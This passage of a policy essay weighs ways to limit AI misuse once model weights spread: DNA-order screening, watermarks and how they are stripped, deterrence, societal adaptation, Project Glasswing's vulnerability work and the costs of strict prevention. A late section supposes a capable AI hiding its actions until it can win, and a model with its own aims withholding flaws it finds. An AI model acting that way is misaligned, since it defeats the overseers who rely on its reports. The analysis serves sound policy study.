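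American rules could also reach many foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and that rules for this market could affect roughly half of global orders because foreign companies want to sell there. The November policy will have a smaller effect because it binds only buyers with federal funding.

### Marks of origin

A faked video can mislead millions of people only if platforms distribute it, so platforms could label or remove synthetic media. They first have to recognise it, and developers can help by adding signed metadata or a watermark. Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, records how a file was made, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include that record. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself.

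*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list in a way that looks random, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts.

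The program that favours green tokens runs alongside the model, so anyone with a private copy of the weights can leave it out. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could likewise switch off its watermark by removing one line of code, as Fernandez and colleagues noted in *The Stable Signature* (2023). They instead trained the watermark into the part of the model that draws the final image, and could still identify more than 90 percent of images after cropping them to a tenth of their size. But Hu and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that fine-tuning could remove this watermark too, with little loss of image quality.

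The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems, including open-source ones, to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. This helps identify the large amount of synthetic media that people make without intending to deceive. But a forger can use a model that doesn't mark its output, so a missing mark doesn't prove that content is genuine. Camera makers have begun to sign genuine photographs instead, which doesn't depend on forgers cooperating, but most genuine pictures will remain unsigned for years.

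Platforms also often fail to act on the marks they receive. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 percent of them. Detectors that look for traces of AI without relying on a mark can also be unreliable. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra and colleagues (2025), tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online, and a standard measure of accuracy was 45 to 50 percent lower than on older benchmarks.

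### Removing intimate images

If the law requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, platforms don't need to know how the images were made. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers both real and AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't.

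A legal duty can greatly increase compliance. Before the act passed, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X for *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They reported half as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on, and X removed all 25 within about a day. They reported the other half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none of them after three weeks.

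Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act, which regulates companies and professional users but not people who use AI for purely personal purposes. It can therefore apply to a company that sells a "nudify" app, but a teenager who runs an image generator at home falls under national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such images if this is likely to cause serious harm.

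The sellers of nudify apps are easier to reach than their users because they need websites, advertising and payments. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californian visitors. Open-weight image generators can make the same kind of images without a website, though they take more effort to set up.

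Somebody also has to find an image before it can be removed. Victims can compute a digital fingerprint of a picture on their own device and give it to participating platforms, which then block matching uploads. A newly generated picture of the same person has a different fingerprint, so someone can evade the block by continuing to make new ones. Platforms can't see images sent in encrypted private messages.

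Banks are often in a better position because they can act before the harm occurs. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about 25 million dollars to criminals after a video call with faked colleagues. A bank can stop this kind of fraud by delaying an unusual transfer and calling the company to confirm it, and it doesn't need to know whether the faces were real. British banks have a financial reason to try, because since October 2024 they have had to repay most victims who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost.

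### Attacks that need nobody's approval

The hackers who used ARTEX against foreign ministries and defence companies had their agents send commands to the victims' computers over the internet, so they didn't need a supplier to fill an order or a platform to publish anything. Internet providers carried the traffic, but most internet traffic is encrypted, and the providers had no practical way to tell an attack from ordinary use.

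Failure also has much milder consequences for such an attacker than for someone who orders dangerous DNA. A blocked command rarely leads to an arrest, so the attacker can keep trying, as the persistent buyer could when refusals had no consequences. If a company's defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each attack, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The attacks have to differ, because repeating a blocked one achieves nothing, but AI agents make it easier to produce many different attacks.

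Some cyberattacks pass through an intermediary that can block them. Email providers filter fraudulent messages, and software repositories delete malicious packages. Criminals who encrypt a victim's files usually demand payment in cryptocurrency, which exchanges can freeze. According to the analysis company Chainalysis, these ransom payments fell from about 1.25 billion dollars in 2023 to about 814 million in 2024. Police action against two large gangs contributed to the fall, and so did more victims refusing to pay. Blocking payments does not stop spies, who want information rather than money.

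For the remaining attacks, control moves to the target, whose owner can repair the flaw the attack depends on or disconnect the machine.

### Punishment and liability

Governments can also punish people who use AI to cause harm. Most of these acts were already crimes. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court convicted a man with no background in computing who had used chatbots to help him write malicious software. Prosecutors had to find him, but they could convict him without controlling the chatbots.

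Finding the people responsible is the hard part. Suppose a fraud earns 10,000 dollars, and the fraudster would give up 200,000 dollars to avoid prison. If police catch one fraudster in a hundred, the expected punishment is equivalent to losing 2,000 dollars, so the fraud is still worth committing. If they catch one in ten, it is equivalent to losing 20,000 dollars, which is more than the fraud earns. Longer sentences could in theory raise the expected punishment by the same amount, but Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), by the American think tank Third Way, estimated that only about three in every thousand reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. That estimate is rough and old, but even an arrest rate several times higher would deter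 few professionals.

The law deters people who are easy to identify and have something to lose, such as employees, registered companies, or a pupil who fakes pictures of a classmate. It does little against people whom another government protects. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and none has stood trial. Charges can still restrict where a suspect travels. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man in Milan whom the United States accused of hacking research on covid vaccines. People who are willing to die in an attack, or are certain they will never be found, have no reason to fear punishment.

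Civil liability makes the person responsible pay for the damage, so it deters only people who can pay. A student with $20,000 who causes $10 million of damage can pay for almost none of it and would lose little more if the damage doubled. Victims may therefore prefer to sue the developer. If the developer published the weights, victims would usually have to show that its carelessness caused harm that somebody else chose to inflict, possibly with an altered copy. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they exempt free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Liability therefore works better against companies that sell a service built on an open-weight model than against anonymous users or volunteers.

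### How the three routes compare

The four tests give different answers for DNA orders, media and payments, and direct attacks.

| Test | DNA orders | Media and payments | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller see? | Suppliers see the sequence and the buyer | Platforms see public posts and banks see transfers, but private messages may be hidden | Mainly the target, if it monitors its systems |
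| Can it intervene? | Yes, before delivery | Platforms mostly after publication, banks before payment | At the target, or later by arresting the attacker |
| What is its coverage? | Few suppliers visibly screen, though probably a larger share of orders | Large platforms and banks within reach of the law | Each owner protects only its own machines |
| How long does it last? | While buyers depend on suppliers and machines that screen | While audiences and money stay with companies that comply | Until the attacker finds another flaw |

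All of these controls remain in place after a developer publishes a model's weights. Screening DNA orders could therefore outlast control over developers by years, but only if laboratories still need suppliers, and benchtop synthesisers reduce that need. The American policy requires these machines to refuse unauthorised jobs, which is meant to preserve the check. Monrad and colleagues consider secure synthesisers necessary for their 2030 goals but know of nobody working full-time on the problem.

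## Does limiting the damage count as control?

A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order and a bank that delays a suspicious transfer both prevent harm without controlling the AI model used to attempt it. Governments could base much more of their AI policy on measures like these, accepting that many people will have a dangerous capability and trying to reduce the damage it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach societal adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities developers create and how far those capabilities spread. The paper compares it with climate policy, where governments cut emissions to slow warming and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

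### From a fraudulent email to a stolen weapon design

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls on models act before the first two steps, and adaptation acts before the other three through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy.

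The running example is a criminal who wants to break into an arms manufacturer's systems and sell what they find to a foreign state. The criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees.

Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government can make punishment likely enough to deter some criminals. Screening DNA orders is also avoidance, because it withholds something the attacker needs.

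Defence is for cases where the criminal sends the emails anyway. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise them and can install software that flags them. It can also restrict the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

Remedy limits the damage if the criminal gets the files. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the foreign state can't be sure which to trust. The government can also give the company's engineers reasons not to work for that state, since a weapon design is hard to use without know-how that isn't written down.

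Several mediocre measures can together provide good protection. Suppose avoidance prevents half of the attempts, defence stops 90 percent of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent of what it was. The real figure would probably be higher, because the least capable criminals are likely to give up first.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations, without claiming that they work. Older technologies provide better evidence. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving brought road deaths down from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. But that decline began many decades after cars became common, whereas new AI capabilities spread within months.

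### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner calls the time society has to prepare the "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that any attempt to keep a fixed capability scarce indefinitely would become steadily more invasive and less effective. She imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

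She would instead use the months between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Operators of power grids and hospitals could rework their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can postpone its end by keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she favours limited delays. Forecasters can make it start earlier by recognising a capability before it fully arrives, for example through trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace some vulnerable software and open-weight models take six months to catch up with the frontier. A forecast three months ahead gives the hospitals nine months, and delaying the frontier model's release by three months as well gives them the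 12 they need.

She doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or essential services could prove very hard to change. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Even without such surprises, the time may be short. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing lag in cybersecurity leaves defenders less time to prepare.

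### What public health means by control

Toner presents this strategy as an alternative to preventing access, while Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on models. In public health, however, "control" has long included limiting the damage. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out definitions from an international workshop.

| Goal | Result | Where | Must the effort continue? | Example |
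|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A locally acceptable level of disease | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of a disease | No cases | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with a specific agent | A defined area | Yes | Measles |
| Eradication | No infections, permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |

Preventing all access to a published model would resemble eradication, because someone would have to find and delete every copy. A government can still aim to eliminate a particular harm in its own country, such as deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals, or to control that harm in the workshop's sense.

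Dowdle's definition of control, like Chin and colleagues', excludes results that come about without deliberate effort. Adaptation to AI therefore counts as control if somebody sets an acceptable level of harm and steers towards it. If thousands of companies improve their security for their own reasons and attacks happen to decline, society has adapted well without anyone being in control.

The definition should also make it hard for politicians to declare victory too early. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals* points out that what health officials now often call "elimination as a public health problem" is formally only control. For leprosy, the target was less than one case per 10,000 people. Experience with leprosy suggests that progress stalls or the disease returns when countries relax after reaching such a target. AI misuse would probably return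 faster, because models would keep improving while defenders relaxed.

### Enough immunity, and attackers who look for gaps

An outbreak can end while many people are still vulnerable. R₀ is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, the average falls to

R = R₀(1 − p)

as *Towards the endgame and beyond* explains. The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, so the share that has to be immune is

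p = 1 − 1/R₀

For a disease with an R₀ of 3, this threshold is 1 − 1/3, or 67 percent. For one with an R₀ of 15, which is typical of measles, it is 93 percent. Imperfect protection therefore may not stop a highly infectious disease. If a vaccine works for 90 percent of people and everybody takes it, R is still 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the outbreak grows.

The same arithmetic applies to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to others at random. If each infected machine would infect three others when none were patched, the worm dies out once more than 67 percent of owners have installed the patch, which also benefits the owners who haven't.

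The epidemic model doesn't fit attackers who choose their targets. Suppose 950 of a country's 1,000 hospitals have repaired a flaw. A worm with an R₀ of 3 would barely spread, because each infected hospital would infect an average of only 0.15 others. But a criminal with an AI agent can scan all 1,000, find the 50 that are still vulnerable and attack those, so the repairs at the other 950 don't protect them.

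Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, compares the contest between attackers and defenders to pathogens evolving to evade vaccines. The comparison is partly fair, but pathogens mutate at random, while attackers can look for the hospital most likely to pay a ransom. A government that wants to control cyberattacks therefore needs to know which organisations are unprotected as well as how many.

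### When attackers gain and when defenders do

Diffusion gives a capability to defenders as well as attackers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

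Getting access to a model first is another advantage. Suppose a program contains 100 exploitable flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If the program's developer repairs those 60 and an attacker's copy of the model later finds the same ones, the attacker can't use any of them. If the attacker's copy finds a random 60 of the original 100, about 24 will still be open (60 × 0.4). Two runs of the same model probably find many of the same flaws but not all, so early access helps but doesn't make the software safe.

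Attackers gain when exploiting a flaw takes less time than repairing it everywhere. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on, while a criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out. The repair can also help attackers by revealing the flaw, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk because many are already poorly defended.

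*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, gives a simple model of the contest between attacker and defender. Let c be the defender's cost per unit of effort and v the value to the defender of a working system. Let d be the attacker's cost per unit of effort and w the attacker's gain if the system fails. If c/v is lower than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If c/v is higher, the defender has to use all its resources and the attacker still keeps attacking.

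Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1,000. A working system is worth $1 million to a hospital, and breaking it would earn a criminal $100,000. The ratio of cost to value is 0.001 for the hospital and 0.01 for the criminal, so the criminal gives up. If AI makes effort ten times cheaper for both, the hospital keeps its advantage. If AI makes attacks 20 times cheaper and leaves the cost of defence alone, the criminal's ratio falls to 0.0005, and the criminal has the advantage.

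Varian's model has one attacker and one target. A real criminal who gives up on one hospital can try another, so a hospital that improves its own ratio may only divert attacks to other hospitals.

### The weakest, the best and the total

How far one organisation's effort protects others depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three rules. Protection depends on everyone's total effort under the ordinary rule, the lowest effort under the weakest-link rule, and the highest effort under the best-shot rule.

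Suppose three organisations put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The total is 16, the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 9. A government then pays for three more units. If they go to the weakest organisation, the minimum rises to 5 and the maximum stays at 9. If they go to the strongest, the maximum rises to 12 and the minimum stays at 2. The total is 19 either way, so under the ordinary rule, which counts only total effort, it doesn't matter who gets the money.

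Cyber defence and pandemic defence each include tasks of all three kinds.

| Rule | Cyber defence | Pandemic defence |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Reducing the overall volume of petty fraud | Slowing transmission with masks and vaccination |
| Weakest link | Keeping intruders out of a connected network | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | Finding a flaw in software that everyone uses | Designing a vaccine |

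One good laboratory can design a vaccine for the whole world, and one good researcher can help everyone who uses a program by reporting a flaw in it. But eradication can fail if the disease persists in a few places, and Dowdle lists countries that don't follow the strategy among the risks of eradication. Similarly, attackers can break into a network through one neglected server.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls furthest short under the best-shot rule, since everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. The shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule, because a member that slacks also reduces its own protection. But Varian shows that when effort is harder for some members than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members, because a bigger group is more likely to include one that finds it very hard.

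The remedy depends on how individual efforts combine. For best-shot tasks, a government can fund a few excellent teams. For weakest-link tasks, it has to help the members that are furthest behind. Nouri recommends giving small utilities, school systems and local governments tested tools and public support. Varian adds that making organisations liable for any failure doesn't produce the right effort in a weakest-link system. Courts do better if they set a standard of due care and hold organisations liable only when they fall below it, which is an argument for minimum security standards.

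### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest attempt to use an adaptation buffer so far began in April 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without help. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them.

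*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Companies with their own security staff made good use of the model. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan. Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious.

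Progress was much slower in open-source software. Companies everywhere rely on it, but small teams, often volunteers, maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90 percent. The maintainers of wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, repaired a flaw that would have let criminals impersonate a bank's website. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

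The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck later went through Anthropic's public records, and Poireault (2026) reports Garrity's figures for early November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

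| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's count of candidates | 37,966 |
| Entries in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Real flaws in the ledger, without duplicates | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of the confirmed flaws in the ledger, or about 4 percent. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries but marked only 15 more as fixed. The ledger understates what the project achieved because it omits fixes that partners made to their own software, and Mozilla alone made 271. Still, seven months is longer than open-weight models usually lag behind the leading models, and most of the listed flaws remained open.

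Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, because it lacked the people to review more. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Checking such reports takes time that the maintainers could spend on repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports, examined 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six as low severity. In Hirshleifer's terms, finding flaws is best-shot work, and Anthropic found them far faster than the many separate maintainers could repair them.

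How much time the defenders had depends on which ability we count. In April, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, researchers gave eight models, some of them small and open-weight, the piece of code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight recognised the flaw. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than searching a whole program for one, but the result suggests that part of the ability was already widespread.

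Open models were slower to learn to write working attacks. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, a founder of the security company Semgrep said in July that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at writing them, although GLM-5.2 had beaten several Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on cyber tasks that month but couldn't reach the hardest levels of a test of writing attacks.

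On 30 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview. If he is right, the buffer lasted about five months. It may have been a little longer, because Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which implies that it was still slightly weaker than Mythos.

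Lambert also described a surge of critical software flaws that became public in late October, which people online called "Black October". He largely stood by his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, though he was nervous about it. So far he sees faster growth in ordinary hacking and no collapse of essential services. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos for months, so its limited effect is weak evidence about what an open release in April would have done.

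### When one event is too many

Disease control works because a society can live with some cases of diarrhoea. A government could similarly set a tolerable level of AI-assisted fraud, since each additional case adds a little harm and banks can compensate the victims. No such level makes sense for engineered pandemics that each kill millions. Bernardi and colleagues partly concede this, noting that adaptation is especially hard where a risk can do permanent damage before anyone responds.

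A government facing such a risk can still set a tolerable probability, but it has to be extremely low. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Halving the annual risk, which would be a great success against fraud, lowers the 50-year risk only to 22 percent. For the 50-year risk to be 1 percent, the annual risk would have to be about one in 5,000.

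Adaptation can also make some intolerable events smaller. Suppose a laboratory-made virus has infected 100 people by the time doctors notice it, and each case infects three others on average. The fifth round of infection after that produces 24,300 new cases. If masks, testing and isolation reduce the average to 0.9, the outbreak fades after about 1,000 cases in total (100 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). A country could recover from an outbreak of that size, though it would still be a disaster.

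Limiting the damage depends on detecting the outbreak early and on having measures strong enough for the virus. Measures that cut transmission by 70 percent would still leave a virus with an R₀ of 15 spreading at 4.5 new infections per case. For threats like that, a government can't rely on limiting the damage and has to keep the capability or the necessary materials away from attackers for as long as it can.

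### Will smaller disasters come first?

A more optimistic reply is that the first catastrophe won't come without warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once they begin, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He expects AI to double the effectiveness of bioterrorism before increasing it a thousandfold. An attack by post that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would panic and ban open-weight models. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their political influence for dangers that give no such warning.

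The history of bioterrorism gives his view some support. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage and alarm governments before anything worse happens.

Alexander concedes that the strongest counter-argument is about timing. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only moderately helpful. Suppose attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and the moderately helpful stage lasts one year. The chance of no attempt, and therefore no warning, during that year is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it doubled the rate, the chance of no warning would fall to 37 percent, which is still uncomfortably high.

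Even if the warning comes, a ban on open weights can't remove the copies people already have. It would help only if the models published so far are just moderately dangerous and the truly dangerous ones are still private. Toner's worry about techniques that suddenly improve old models applies here too. Investigators would also have to find out that the attacker had used AI, which is difficult if the model ran on a private machine.

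### Systems that act against everyone's wishes

All of these arguments assume that a person is misusing a tool. Toner says hers doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. She writes that societies have a lot of experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than the people who built them.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to perform better. Regulators could keep AI out of certain important roles until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval or audits for the rest, and remove systems that decide badly. These measures could work while people can still recognise and reverse bad decisions.

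These measures would help much less against a system that deliberately hides what it is doing. Adaptation relies on learning from incidents. Criminals are numerous, impatient and often careless, so they give warnings unintentionally, but Alexander expects a very capable AI system with hostile aims to avoid causing any incidents until it is ready to win. Threats of punishment might also have no effect on it.

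Defenders who rely on AI also need to be able to trust it. Project Glasswing works only if Mythos reports the flaws it finds, and a model with its own aims might not. Chin and colleagues' condition that a controller needs helpers with compatible goals applies to software as much as to employees.

A buffer might still help if the leading hosted models were trustworthy and only the open-weight models that followed them were dangerous. Alexander thinks the hosted models could then use their lead of about six months to warn people and prepare defences. But he also says nobody yet knows how to make AI systems, including those the defenders would use, reliably share human aims.

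## What does keeping control cost, and who would hold it?

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software and which had to wait. People who call for "control over AI" often don't say who would have it. A developer's power to withdraw a model can leave the hospitals, companies and governments that rely on it with less control, because they can lose access without having done anything wrong.

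### A country with its own copy

Ukraine chose Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, for its national language model. A Ukrainian contributor to a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Once Ukraine has the weights, it can run and fine-tune Gemma on its own machines without a foreign host or a foreign government's permission. If it had built its services on Claude Fable 5, they would have stopped working on 12 June, when an American order led Anthropic to shut that model off. Nobody can recall a copy of Gemma's weights, which an American official may see as a danger and a Ukrainian official may see as a reason to choose the model.

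Many governments have made similar choices. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts 184 "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Through these projects, governments try to depend less on foreign suppliers. Most of the national models whose base is known are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. Three-fifths of those bases are American, but Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen.

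Other governments train models from scratch because they fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. About 40 percent of the national model projects do this, and all of the resulting models are far behind the frontier. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

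A country that downloads a model has lasting control over a fixed capability, but it doesn't control its access to frontier models. Google decides whether to publish another Gemma, and the country still needs a supply of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of the regions where cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. The United States and China had 49 of them, and the rest of the world had 52.

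Some analysts doubt that free weights bring any independence. Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the telecoms equipment that China supplied cheaply to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe could exchange one dependency for another. The telecoms comparison is only partly fair, because Ethiopia couldn't copy its equipment, whereas any company with suitable servers can host Qwen. But a country that builds its software around one developer's models will find it costly to switch when the new versions stop coming.

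Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that most governments want "AI agency" more than self-sufficiency. AI agency is a government's ability to make and carry out its own choices, which is close to Chin and colleagues' definition of control. A policy that keeps strong models scarce would take away some of that agency.

### The case for strict prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting such losses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce material, but physicists couldn't have known this before doing the research. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear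 explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also can't reliably solve serious coordination problems among themselves. And human motives vary so much that some people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

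The last feature matters because the world has so many people. If one person in a million has such motives, that is 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If all of them could make a pandemic virus at home and the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still succeed.

Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives, but expects neither to be enough in general. This leaves policing effective enough to stop attacks before they happen, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour and officials check what it finds. He knows such a system could help a tyranny last forever. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

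*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Wang, proposes a narrower programme. Its goal is to keep dangerous AI capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track high-end chips through shipping records, inventories and location checks, much as they track uranium. Developers would protect their model weights from theft, and AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers are supposed to do.

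Under this programme, the great powers would keep their frontier models. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage, because a state that sees a rival close to dominance could attack that rival's data centres or disrupt its training runs. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The programme would monitor chips rather than people, so it is much less intrusive than Bostrom's tags. It is also weaker, because protecting weights from theft doesn't help when a developer publishes them, and because older capabilities need fewer and fewer chips.

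### More to inspect each year

A government that wants to stop unauthorised people from training a model with a fixed capability has to inspect more places every year. The table extends the earlier example, in which the capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It shows how many H100 chips would be needed to do the training in a month at 30 percent utilisation.

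| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for one month | Who can get that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 130,000 | The largest developers and cloud companies |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4,800 | Many large companies |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 180 | Universities and start-ups |
| 9 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 7 | Anyone who can rent a single server |

The last row is speculative, since efficiency may improve more slowly for small training runs. But distillation or published weights could make the capability available long before the ninth year. The government would then have to search private machines for copies of the weights.

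The more machines a monitoring program searches, the more innocent people it investigates. Suppose a million people own a suitable machine and ten of them plan an attack. A program that flags 99 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else would flag nearly all the attackers, along with about 10,000 innocent owners. The police would have to search about a thousand innocent people's computers for each attacker they found.

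Supporters of prevention can avoid this outcome by setting a limit in advance. A government could restrict a capability while only large companies can reach it, then stop once enforcement would require searching homes. In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters to set such limits by saying whether they would accept a ban on open weights, government approval for every new model, or limits on where researchers may travel. If supporters don't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow as models improve.

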